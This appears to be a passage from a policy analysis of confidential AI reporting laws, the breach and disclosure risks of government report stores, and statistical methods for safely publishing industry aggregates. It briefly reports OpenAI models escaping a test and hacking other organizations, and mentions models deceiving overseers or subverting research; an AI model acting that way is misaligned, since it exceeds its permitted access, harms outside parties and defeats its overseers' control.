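| AI Incident Reporting Act | U.S. Department of Commerce | Detailed reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities within seven days | Introduced in June 2026; in committee in July |

Neither of the two state laws requires companies to report on automated research specifically. Fist and colleagues note that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The laws do require companies to report on catastrophic risk, including risk from models used internally, so the reports can touch on automation indirectly.

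California lawmakers first considered making companies publish risk assessments of internally used models, but required them to send confidential summaries to the state instead, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This change created a government store of the summaries. The office that receives them must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. But officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). When they do, they must consider the risk to trade secrets and cybersecurity.

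New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The new office will run two reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Much of how it protects them will depend on regulations, which the department has broad power to write (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). New York's freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as business information whose release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company that supplied it.

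The European Union can ask for the most technical detail. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation that covers "training methodologies and techniques", key design choices, data and the computing power used in training. This documentation reaches at least the third step, technique, on the scale of existence, size, technique and execution. Most of it stays with the company until the AI Office requests it. Companies that signed the July 2025 code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. Under Article 78 of the act, authorities must request only data that is "strictly necessary", secure it properly and delete it once they no longer need it.

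The United States had a federal reporting program for about a year. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to collect information from AI developers. The Department of Commerce proposed a rule that September to make the reporting permanent, but never finalized it, as Fist and colleagues note. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The act forbids officials to publish information a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison.

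Two bills would create a new federal store of company reports. The larger bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to whom companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would send their quarterly summaries. The very largest companies would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, whose reports would go to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary would have to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict access to those with a "specific need to know".

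Under another provision, a company could redact its public reports to protect a trade secret or its cybersecurity, but would then have to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The store would therefore contain the passages that companies considered too sensitive to publish. The Under Secretary would have 180 days both to set up the confidential channels and to write most of the regulations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists these duties and criticizes how little the bill does to establish the office responsible for them. If that criticism is right, security would compete for staff and attention with the office's other work in its first six months.

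In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI models. In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026) judged much weaker in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

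The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which has a single Republican sponsor, is the only one of the six that would make automated research a trigger for reporting. A developer would have to file if a model, "when unprompted", had shown that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research in ways that might have serious implications for national security or public safety. The filing would need a detailed description, so it could reveal more than the fact that the capability exists. Incident filings would also cover any known attack method, system vulnerability or safeguard failure. Villasenor warns that a stolen database would help hackers break into companies, and this applies strongly to incident filings, at least until the company fixes the flaw.

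### Five companies and one store

A government store holds every company's report, so one break-in or one disloyal official can expose them all. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their secrets in a given year, and that each company's secrets are worth 1 unit. Their expected losses are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 units a year. If all five then file reports with one agency, and its store has a 5% chance of a breach each year, the store could add as much as 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 units a year to those losses.

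If a report is worth a fraction *h* as much as the company's own files, the government store adds 0.05 × 5 × *h* = 0.25*h* to expected losses.

| Share of value in each report | Added yearly loss | Increase in expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.005 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 25% |

These increases are slightly too high. In a year when the store is breached, on average one company in ten will have lost its files anyway, so the true increases are nine-tenths as large.

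The number of companies doesn't affect the percentages, because having twenty companies instead of five would quadruple the expected losses from both the store and the companies' own systems. Pooling the reports mainly makes the worst case more likely. If thefts from the companies are independent, the chance that all five lose their secrets in the same year is one in 100,000, while the chance that all five lose their reports together is one in 20. Losing all the reports would be a minor problem if they were brief risk summaries, but a disaster for the whole industry if they described how each company trains its models.

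The reports' contents also affect whether a spy would target the store. If each report is worth 2% of a company's files, the five together are worth a tenth of one company's files, so a capable spy would rather target a company. If each is worth more than 20%, the five together are worth more than any single company's files. The store may also be worth more than the sum of its reports, because a spy can compare five companies' answers to the same questions and see which company is furthest ahead. Reports that contain no techniques could therefore be worth more than 2% each.

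The example assumes that the government guards its store better than the companies guard their own files. If the store instead had a 20% chance of a breach, twice the chance at each company, it would add 4% to expected losses with the 2% reports and double them with the 50% reports.

Extra copies have a similar effect. The FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general opt in to receive the quarterly summaries and incident reports. Suppose four did, and each of the five government copies had an independent 5% chance of a breach. The chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Expected losses would then rise by 4.5% at the low end and 113% at the high end.

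The same bill could reduce the number of reports that companies send to states. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new requirements for audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, a clause aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. But each state whose attorney general opted in would hold a copy of the federal reports.

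A store can also prevent theft. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to report credible attempts to steal model weights, and let the Department of Commerce share those reports with intelligence agencies. If one company's report helped the government warn the other four, thefts might become less common. To cancel the added risk from 2% reports, the warnings would only have to lower each company's yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 9.9%, but 50% reports would require a drop to 7.5%, which is much less plausible.

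The summaries California collects are probably near the low end of this range, because they cover risk, not technique. The European Union's technical documentation could be much closer to the high end if the AI Office requested all of it from several companies and kept it in one place.

### What intruders have reached in government systems

Nobody knows how likely an intruder is to get into such a store, but U.S. agencies have publicly described several breaches of systems that held sensitive information.

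| Breach | What officials say intruders took or reached | What officials have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, made public in 2015 | Background investigation records on 21.5 million people, personnel records on 4.2 million and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints | That anyone had misused the records, as of the office's July 2015 announcement |
| Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, 2016 | Unpublished company earnings, which traders used for at least $4.1 million in profits | That the intruders worked for a state |
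| Commerce Department email, 2023 | Mail from several accounts, including that of the commerce secretary | That company filings were in the stolen mail |
| Chemical Security Assessment Tool, January 2024 | Possible access to chemical sites' security plans and vulnerability assessments | That anyone copied the data |
| Federal courts' case filing system, 2025 | "Escalated cyberattacks" on a system that includes sealed documents | Which sealed documents intruders obtained |

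The personnel office breach is the largest of these and the one Villasenor cites, but it exposed people's private histories rather than business secrets. The closest parallel to AI reports is that the government held the records together, which made them more valuable. One employee's form reveals little, but a foreign intelligence service can learn from millions of them who has a security clearance, whom they know and who has debts.

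The intrusion at the Securities and Exchange Commission is a better comparison because the thieves wanted companies' filings. They exploited a flaw in a part of the system that companies used for test filings, some of which contained real results. The commission's 2019 complaint alleged that traders used the stolen information before at least 157 earnings announcements. The commission detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trades, so for about a year the companies had no way of knowing this either. A stolen description of a training method could remain useful for much longer than unpublished earnings, which lose their value on the day of the announcement. Companies preparing to sell stock, including Anthropic in 2026, submit their confidential drafts through the same filing system.

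The department whose email was stolen in 2023 also ran the 2024 reporting program, and both federal bills would put it in charge. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the theft, attributed it to a group affiliated with China and called it preventable. The board mostly blamed Microsoft, which ran the email service and had lost control of a signing key that the intruders used. The department could therefore have lost the email even if it had followed its own security rules. Even if only a few people can open an AI company's report, they will probably discuss it with each other, and restricting access to the store does not protect what they write in email.

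The chemical security tool held descriptions of how facilities protect themselves, much like the AI incident reports that Congress is considering. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the tool, said it had encrypted the information and found no evidence that anyone removed it. The known damage is less troubling than the fact that the agency was still holding files for a program that no longer operated. Congress had let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the intrusion.

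Revoking the 2023 executive order stopped further AI reports but did not by itself erase those already filed. The EU's duty to delete data reduces the risk that old reports are stolen. Neither the reporting sections of the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act sets a date for the government to delete what it receives. If five companies filed each quarter, a store would hold 20 reports after a year and 100 after five years. The secrets in old reports may be stale, but a long series of reports would show how each company's strategy had changed.

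The 2025 attacks followed an earlier compromise, which the judiciary disclosed in January 2021. In response to that compromise, the judiciary told courts to accept highly sensitive documents on paper or a portable device and to keep them on stand-alone computers. In August 2025 it announced further protections and acknowledged that some sealed filings contain proprietary information. The official account does not establish whether the intruders obtained any company's trade secrets.

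A company can lose documents held by a regulator even if its own security does not fail. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed documents that BioNTech and Pfizer had submitted for approval of their COVID-19 vaccine. The companies said nobody had breached their own systems. Some of the stolen documents later appeared online, and the agency said the intruders had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. An AI company might face the same problem if someone released a doctored incident report and the company could not correct it without publishing the original.

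Officials and contractors can also take information they are allowed to see. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, stole the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people and gave them to news organizations. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in January 2024. This was not espionage, but a foreign state that recruited someone with similar access to AI reports could get them without breaking into government systems.

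These cases show that government stores can fail, but not how often, because the government runs thousands of systems and people remember the failures. All five U.S. cases in the table involved unclassified systems, so they are weak evidence about a store on a classified network. AI companies can lose data too, and an agency with a poor record might still guard a summary better than a young company guards its source code.

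The Federation of American Scientists takes a more favorable view in its proposal for a voluntary AI incident reporting hub. It argues that many federal agencies are equipped to handle sensitive and valuable data, and names the Aviation Safety Reporting System as one model for the hub. The Federal Aviation Administration funds the system and NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have sent it more than two million reports since 1976, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

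That record is impressive, but NASA's system is easier to protect than a store of AI company reports would be. NASA removes identifying details before a report enters the database and sends reporters back the part of the form with their name, so a thief who copied the whole database would get accounts of near misses without names. AI reports are harder to anonymize because there are few large developers and a regulator often needs to know which company filed. NASA's system also collects safety reports from individuals, not business secrets from companies. It is hard to find a similarly long and well-documented record for a store of business secrets, perhaps because agencies seldom have reason to announce that no breach has occurred.

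### Release under public records laws

A confidential report can also leave the government lawfully. Even a foreign national or a rival company can file a request under the U.S. Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release the records unless an exemption applies. The fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

The Supreme Court broadened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received from the federal food stamp program. Lower courts had applied an older test that let the government withhold such figures only if releasing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually"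 treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

This gives AI companies strong protection for figures they have never published, such as a detailed breakdown of compute, but less for figures they sometimes announce. A company that tells investors how much of its code AI writes can't easily argue that it customarily keeps that number private. The information must also be commercial or financial. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information is not commercial merely because releasing it would have commercial consequences. A report that a model deceived its overseers might therefore be harder to withhold under this exemption than a report on spending.

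A reporting law can avoid these arguments by exempting the reports from disclosure in its own text. Any such law enacted since 2009 must cite the specific paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act that recognizes these exemptions. The AI Incident Reporting Act includes the citation and overrides state and local disclosure laws. The FRONTIER Act's exemption covers only material that the Under Secretary receives under the section on outside assessors. Quarterly summaries and incident reports come under a different section, so they would have to rely on the general exemptions. The bill also cites the Freedom of Information Act as a whole instead of the specific paragraph, which could give someone requesting an assessment grounds to challenge the exemption. Congress could fix both problems with small changes to the bill's wording.

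The federal act applies only to federal agencies, so each state's records law would determine whether a member of the public could get a quarterly summary from its attorney general. A requester could try whichever participating state had the weakest protection.

An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt passages. A heavily redacted incident report could still confirm that a certain company filed on a certain date, and someone could combine this with news of a product delay or a sudden departure. Companies usually get a chance to object first, because a 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify a business before releasing information it has marked as confidential. The business can then sue to stop the release.

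Under the European Union's rules on public access to documents, EU institutions must refuse access where disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". A journalist who asked the AI Office for a report on a dangerous model could argue that such an interest exists. The fourth U.S. exemption has no such exception, so a U.S. requester could not obtain a confidential business record simply by showing that the public had good reason to read it.

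### Subpoenas and sharing between agencies

Congress can demand documents that are exempt from disclosure under public records laws. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and committees can subpoena both agencies and companies. Members usually agree to handle business secrets carefully, but they have unusual legal protection if they don't. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a senator who had read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders of certain reports, within 48 hours if the reports involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It does not specify whether those leaders would receive the report itself or only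 a description.

Executive branch staff face stricter rules. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. That may deter a careless or talkative official, but it is unlikely to do much to deter someone working for a foreign government, who already risks up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage.

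Agencies often collect reports in order to share them with other agencies. For example, an office in the Department of Commerce may need intelligence analysts to help judge whether a foreign state was behind an attempted theft. But each transfer creates another copy, and the second agency may have different staff and systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act applies its protections and limits on use to any agency that receives a report, but these legal terms cannot remove the added security risk of keeping the report on two systems.

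Lawsuits can give more people access to a report. The parties in a court case can obtain a document that an agency may keep from the public, usually under an order that limits who may read it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would prevent the use of a report in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings against the company that filed it, which might make companies more candid. The ban does not clearly cover a case against someone else, such as a suit between two other companies over a stolen technique. A company that goes to court to keep its report secret may also have to explain the secret to the judge. If it does so in a sealed electronic filing, it adds another copy to the court filing system that intruders attacked in 2025.

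## Why industry totals can reveal single companies

A government that collects sensitive metrics confidentially could still publish industry-wide aggregates, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Statistical agencies have long published totals from companies' confidential returns, but most of those totals cover many companies, while only three to six companies lead AI development. In such a small group, a company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn a lot about the others. This is a form of re-identification, which means working out one company's figure from an aggregate.

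### Subtracting a known figure

In the simplest case, described by a former Census Bureau economist in EIG's *A new threat to economic data*, a small county has two breweries. If an agency publishes the exact number of brewery workers in the county, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the competitor employs. With three breweries, an owner learns only the sum of the other two, but two owners who shared their figures could work out the third's.

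They might not even have to meet. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer et al., 2025), a guide for national statistical offices, points out that a financial adviser who works for several companies could do the same subtraction. AI companies have closer ties than a shared adviser. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic and sell it computing power, so each could subtract part of Anthropic's figure from the total along with its own.

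An average is no safer than a total, because anyone who knows the number of companies can convert one into the other. Percentages can reveal even more because they can't exceed 100. Suppose three companies report that AI writes an average of 90% of their code, and one company's own share is 85%. That company can work out that the three shares add up to 270, so the other two add up to 185, and each of those must be between 85% and 100%. Counts of incidents have a similar weakness. If the industry total is seven and one company reported all seven, it knows that its competitors reported none.

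A foreign intelligence service has no figure of its own to subtract from an industry total, so from a total of 100 it learns only that no company's figure is higher than 100. But if it has a source inside one company, it can subtract that company's figure from the total to narrow down all the others.

### Three tests for a safe total

Statistical offices use simple tests to decide whether a total is safe to publish. In the formulas below, *X* is the total and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the companies' figures, from largest to smallest.

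The minimum frequency rule requires a total to have at least a set number of contributors, usually three. Branches of the same company count as one contributor, so Google and Google DeepMind would count once.

Under the (*n*, *k*) dominance rule, an agency withholds the total if the *n* largest companies account for more than *k*% of it:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (*k*/100) · *X*

Some agencies have applied this rule only to the largest company, which Hundepool and colleagues consider inadequate. Suppose the two largest companies account for 50 and 49 of a total of 100. The largest is far below a limit of 90%, so the total can be published. But the second-largest can subtract its own 49 from the total and conclude that the largest has at most 51, which is only 2% above the true figure.

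The p% rule is designed to prevent this. An agency withholds the total if

*X* − x₁ − x₂ < (*p*/100) · x₁

The left side is the remainder, the combined figure of every company except the top two. If the second company estimates the leader's figure by subtracting its own from the total, its estimate is too high by this remainder. The rule therefore ensures that the estimate is at least *p*% too high. Any other company acting alone has a smaller figure to subtract, so its estimate is even further above the leader's true figure.

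The next table applies the rule to two invented industries, with *p* set at 10. In each, four companies report how much computing power they use for internal inference.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' figures | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 70, 24, 4, 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Remainder | 20 | 6 |
| Threshold (10% of the leader) | 5 | 7 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |
| Second company's upper limit for the leader | 70 (40% too high) | 76 (9% too high) |

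Both industries have four companies and the same total, so counting contributors would not distinguish them. The total is unsafe in the second case because the two smallest companies are too small to hide the leader's figure. A total for three companies of equal size would pass easily, since each company could conclude only that neither competitor's figure was more than twice its true value. An agency would have to withhold the total when one company is far ahead, which is when the public might most want to know.

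A dominance rule that covers the top two companies gives the same answers here if *k* is 90.9, which corresponds to a *p* of 10. The top two have 80% of the total in the first case and 94% in the second. But this rule can also withhold totals unnecessarily. If three companies contribute 48, 44 and 8 to a total of 100, the top two have 92%, so the total fails the dominance rule. It passes the p% rule because the second company could only work out that the leader has at most 56, which is 17% above the true figure. Hundepool and colleagues recommend the p% rule for this reason.

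They also call it "absolutely essential" to keep the value of *p* secret. In the first case, a second company that knows *p* is 10 can infer, because the total was published, that the remainder is at least a tenth of the leader's figure. The leader and the remainder add up to 70, so the leader has at most 70 ÷ 1.1, or about 64. The estimate is now 27% too high instead of 40%.

### What competitors already know

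The p% rule assumes that the second company knows nothing about the smaller companies. Suppose that in the first case the third company files to sell stock, and the filing reveals its figure of 15. The second company can subtract that and its own 30 from the total, which lowers its estimate of the leader's figure from 70 to 55, only 10% too high. If the fourth company's figure also became public, the second company would know the leader's figure exactly. Anthropic's S-1 has already made some of its computing costs public. An agency that had published a total before such a filing could not withdraw it.

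Hundepool and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 99 of 100 companies have to publish their figures because they are on the stock market. Anyone could subtract those 99 figures from the industry total to find the last company's figure. The researchers doubt that an agency should therefore treat every total with fewer than 101 contributors as unsafe, because it usually can't tell which totals are exposed like this. With only four AI companies, an agency could search for public information about each one before publishing anything.

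Competitors may have good estimates without having exact figures. Under the (*p*, *q*) rule, the agency assumes that the second company can already estimate the remainder to within *q*%, and withholds the total if the remainder is less than (*p*/*q*) · x₁. In the first case, if the second company can estimate the remainder of 20 only to within 50%, its estimate of the leader could be wrong by 10 units, or 20%. The threshold is 10, so the agency can publish the total. If the second company can estimate the remainder to within 20%, its estimate of the leader is wrong by at most 4 units, or 8%. The threshold rises to 25, so the agency must withhold the total. The lower value of *q* may be more realistic for total computing power, which outsiders can estimate much better than internal inference.

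A company can also sign a waiver accepting the risk of exposure, and the agency then has to protect only the companies that haven't signed one. If the leader in the second case signs, the largest company left to protect is the second company, with 24. The leader could subtract its own 70 from the total and work out that the second company has at most 30. That is 25% too high, so the agency could publish the total. However, if the leader also announced its 70, the third company could subtract both that and its own 4 and work out that the second company has at most 26, which is only 8% too high.

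### Comparing successive totals

Two totals that are safe separately can reveal a company's figure when someone subtracts one from the other, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose an agency publishes the first case's total of 100, and then a fifth company starts to report. To keep its series consistent, the agency adds the new company's past figures and revises the total for the same quarter to 112. Anyone, including a spy who doesn't know any company's figure, can subtract 100 from 112 and learn that the new company's figure for that quarter is 12.

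The agency could instead include the newcomer only from the next quarter. Readers would have to allow for growth at the other four companies. If the total rises from 100 to 120 and the others grew by 5% to 10%, the newcomer accounts for 10 to 15. The same subtraction works when a company leaves the group. Readers will often know which company joined, because a reporting law sets a public threshold and large AI investments make the news.

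Differencing can also work when the group stays the same but readers know about a change at one company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI cut one class of chip allocation by 59%. If a published total for those chips had fallen by 20 units during the cut, while other companies' use stayed level, readers could have worked out that OpenAI normally used about 34 units.

An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the same group of companies throughout a series and publishing less often. A fixed group would leave out new companies, though, and one of them might be unusually good at automating research.

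### Withheld figures that readers can recalculate

A grand total can also let readers work out a withheld figure. Suppose the industry in the second case uses 300 units of computing power: 140 for training, 60 for experiments and 100 for internal inference. The agency withholds the inference figure because it fails the p% rule, but readers can calculate it by subtracting the other two figures from 300.

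The agency therefore has to withhold a second figure that is harmless by itself, a practice called complementary suppression. If it withholds training, readers know only that training and internal inference add up to 240. The agency must also test this combined figure. If the four companies' combined figures are 130, 69, 24 and 17, the remainder is 41 and the threshold is 13, so the combination is safe. It might not be safe if the leader dominated training as well. In either case, a table with three uses of computing power shows only experiments and the grand total, and omits internal inference, the figure that best tracks automation.

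Larger tables are harder to protect. Hundepool and colleagues give an example with four withheld figures in two rows and two columns. The rows add up to 7 and 3, and the columns to 6 and 4. The figure in the first row and first column must be between 3 and 6. It can't exceed its column's total of 6, and it must be at least 3 because the other figure in that column can't exceed its row's total of 3. Statistical offices use software to calculate such ranges before they publish a table. An AI report that broke down computing power by use, country and quarter would give readers many more totals to work with.

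### Adding noise

Instead of withholding a total, an agency can change it by a random amount. Differential privacy is a way to choose that amount so that the published total reveals little about any one contributor, even to someone who knows all the others' figures. The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. If one company's figure changed to any other permitted value, the probability of any published result would rise by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1.

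The most common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *B*/ε, where *B* is the most that any one company can change the total. If each company's figure can range from 0 to 50 and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 71, while the true total in the first case is only 100. With this much noise, the published total would be wrong by over 50 more than a third of the time and negative about one time in 15.

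The noise is so large because it has to hide the largest company, no matter how many others there are. In an industry of 1,000 companies with the same limit and an average figure of 25, the total would be 25,000, and noise of 71 would hardly matter. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* praises the Census Bureau's version of this approach for quantifying disclosure risk and giving a worst-case guarantee. With only four companies, the noise needed for that guarantee makes the total almost useless.

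A weaker guarantee would require less noise, but reducing the standard deviation to 10 would require an ε of about 7, which raises the factor from 2.7 to more than 1,000. Regular publication increases the risk because each release reveals a little more. To keep the combined ε at 1 over four quarterly totals, the agency could use an ε of 0.25 for each, but the standard deviation for each quarter would then be about 283.

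Simpler kinds of noise distort totals less. EIG explains that for County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau multiplies each business's employment by a random number close to 1. If an agency used random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 in the first case, the total would typically be wrong by only 3 or 4 units. But this method doesn't have the guarantee of differential privacy. A rival could also average out the noise over many reports, unless the agency always used the same factor for the same company.

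The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, 2026, bans both kinds of noise in the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must now prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The department says this will help maintain public confidence in the data. John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the Census Bureau, said of plans for the 2030 census that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", according to NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

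The ban would probably do little harm to AI reporting. It applies only to those two agencies, so it would not automatically cover the AI office that the FRONTIER Act would create in the same department. Even if it did, with so few companies, a range would usually be more useful than a precise-looking number with a large random error.

### Calculating a total without collecting the figures

Secure multi-party computation lets companies calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In a simple version with four companies, a company with a figure of 50 splits it into four random pieces that add up to 50, such as 17, −60, 81 and 12. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other three companies, which do the same with their own figures. Each company then adds up the four pieces it holds and announces the sum. The four sums add up to the industry total of 100, but no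 company has seen another's figure. Real systems draw the pieces from a far larger range so that a single piece reveals nothing.

This removes the need for a government store of company figures that an intruder could steal. But the published total is still 100, so the second company can still subtract its own 30 and conclude that the leader's figure is at most 70. To limit what people can infer from the result, the companies could build the p% rule into the calculation, so that it releases the total only if the total passes the rule, or they could have it release only a range.

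The method also makes it harder to catch a company that enters a false figure. A company that entered 0 instead of 30 would lower the published total from 100 to 70. It would know that the 70 belonged entirely to its competitors, who would be misled about the industry total. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. An agency that received full reports could at least compare them with a company's accounts.

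### Concentrated industries in official statistics

U.S. agencies have dealt with this problem in other industries for decades. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) describes their rules at the time. The Bureau of Economic Analysis applied the p% rule to its surveys of international investment, which automatically ruled out publishing any figure based on only one or two companies. Very rarely, a surveyed company had granted a waiver. The Census Bureau used the p% rule for its Economic Census, and the Energy Information Administration used the (*p*, *q*) rule for many of its surveys. None of the three agencies published the values it used in its rule. The Internal Revenue Service required at least three contributors for state and national figures and ten for smaller areas. The ten-contributor minimum would rule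 out any total for the leading AI companies.

The agencies have changed some of their methods since then. The U.S. Census Bureau used both noise and suppression for the 2017 Economic Census. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression and can continue to do so, according to the bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Quarterly Financial Report will return to suppression, and the bureau is looking for an alternative to noise for County Business Patterns.

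As of 2005, the Energy Information Administration published some data on energy supply with no protection against re-identification. A few large companies dominated these markets, so withholding every sensitive figure would have removed much of the information the public needed. The agency first proposed the policy and asked for public comments. It then warned companies, when it requested their data, that a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate what they had reported.

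A government could make the same choice for AI, though it would be easier to defend for computing's share of research spending than for a detailed breakdown of computing power. The choice might also make companies less cooperative. Hundepool and colleagues note that a company that expects others to work out its figure may refuse to answer a voluntary survey or give inaccurate answers to a compulsory one.

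### Aggregates that remain useful

A competitor learns less from a wide range than from an exact total. In the second case, suppose the company with 24 has guessed correctly that the two smallest companies have about 6 between them. If the agency reports a total between 90 and 110, that company can place the leader between 60 and 80, close to the true 70. If the reported range is 75 to 150, it can only place the leader between 45 and 120. Readers will learn more when the total moves into the next range, because they will know that it has just passed 150. The agency can make the timing less precise by reporting only once a year.

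It could also report only whether the total rose, fell or stayed about the same. This would show whether companies were devoting more computing power to research agents, but not how much they used. A competitor would learn little from this unless its own use had moved in the opposite direction.

Delaying publication makes the figures less useful to competitors. OpenAI's use of coding agents has recently doubled about once a month, and at that rate a six-month-old figure would be a sixty-fourth of the current one. The delay also makes the figures less useful as a public warning, and Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics already measure automation only after it has happened. Officials could still see the current figures in the confidential reports.

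Averages over several years hide the timing of individual training runs and changes of strategy, but only if the periods don't overlap. Suppose an agency publishes a three-year total of 300 for 2025 to 2027 and 390 for 2026 to 2028. The total for 2028 must be 90 higher than the total for 2025, so anyone who knows that the 2025 total was 40 can work out that the 2028 total was 130.

Even an aggregate that is safe to disclose can mislead. If four companies report research speedups of 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7, the average is 1.5, the same as if all four had reported 1.5. The average hides the fact that one company is speeding up much more than the others. Chan and colleagues also warn that combined figures could mislead if companies define their categories differently.

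| Policy question | Aggregate that could help answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are companies giving research agents more computing power? | Direction of change | Doesn't show how much |
| Roughly how much computing power do the agents use? | A wide range, once a year | Misses changes within the range |
| Did AI research speed up over the past few years? | Delayed averages over separate periods | Comes too late for a warning |
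| Are AI systems trying to subvert research more often? | Direction of change in reported incidents | Better detection also raises the count |
| Is one company far ahead of the others? | None | An average conceals the leader |
| Has a particular company passed a danger threshold? | None | Requires that company's own figures |

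## How much disclosure adds to what already leaks

Publishing figures that identify a single company does little harm if foreign spies already have them. Judging a disclosure means comparing what a capable spy would know with and without the report. In the example of the ten secret projects, a report that identified the best one was worth 22.8 to a spy, but if there is an 80% chance that the spy already knows which one it is, the report adds only about 4.6 on average. Nobody can measure that probability for a real company. The best evidence comes from companies' security records and known thefts, and both have large gaps.

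### Access inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were raising concerns about its security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report sourced to five people familiar with the company. They took their concerns to senior executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. A major complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to it could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the company's research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily.

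OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all of the company's code. OpenAI and one of the five people said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. The complaints come from anonymous sources and concern what outsiders could have taken, so they are not evidence that anyone took it.

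An outside test gives the complaints some support. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They submitted one harmless change to show that they had been there, and stopped without reading the source code. The test showed that a small, skilled team could get in, but not how much a thief would have found there or whether the team could have reached the work that OpenAI guards separately.

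OpenAI initially dismissed several security flaws found by independent researchers, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had also warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped a test and attacked other organizations. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

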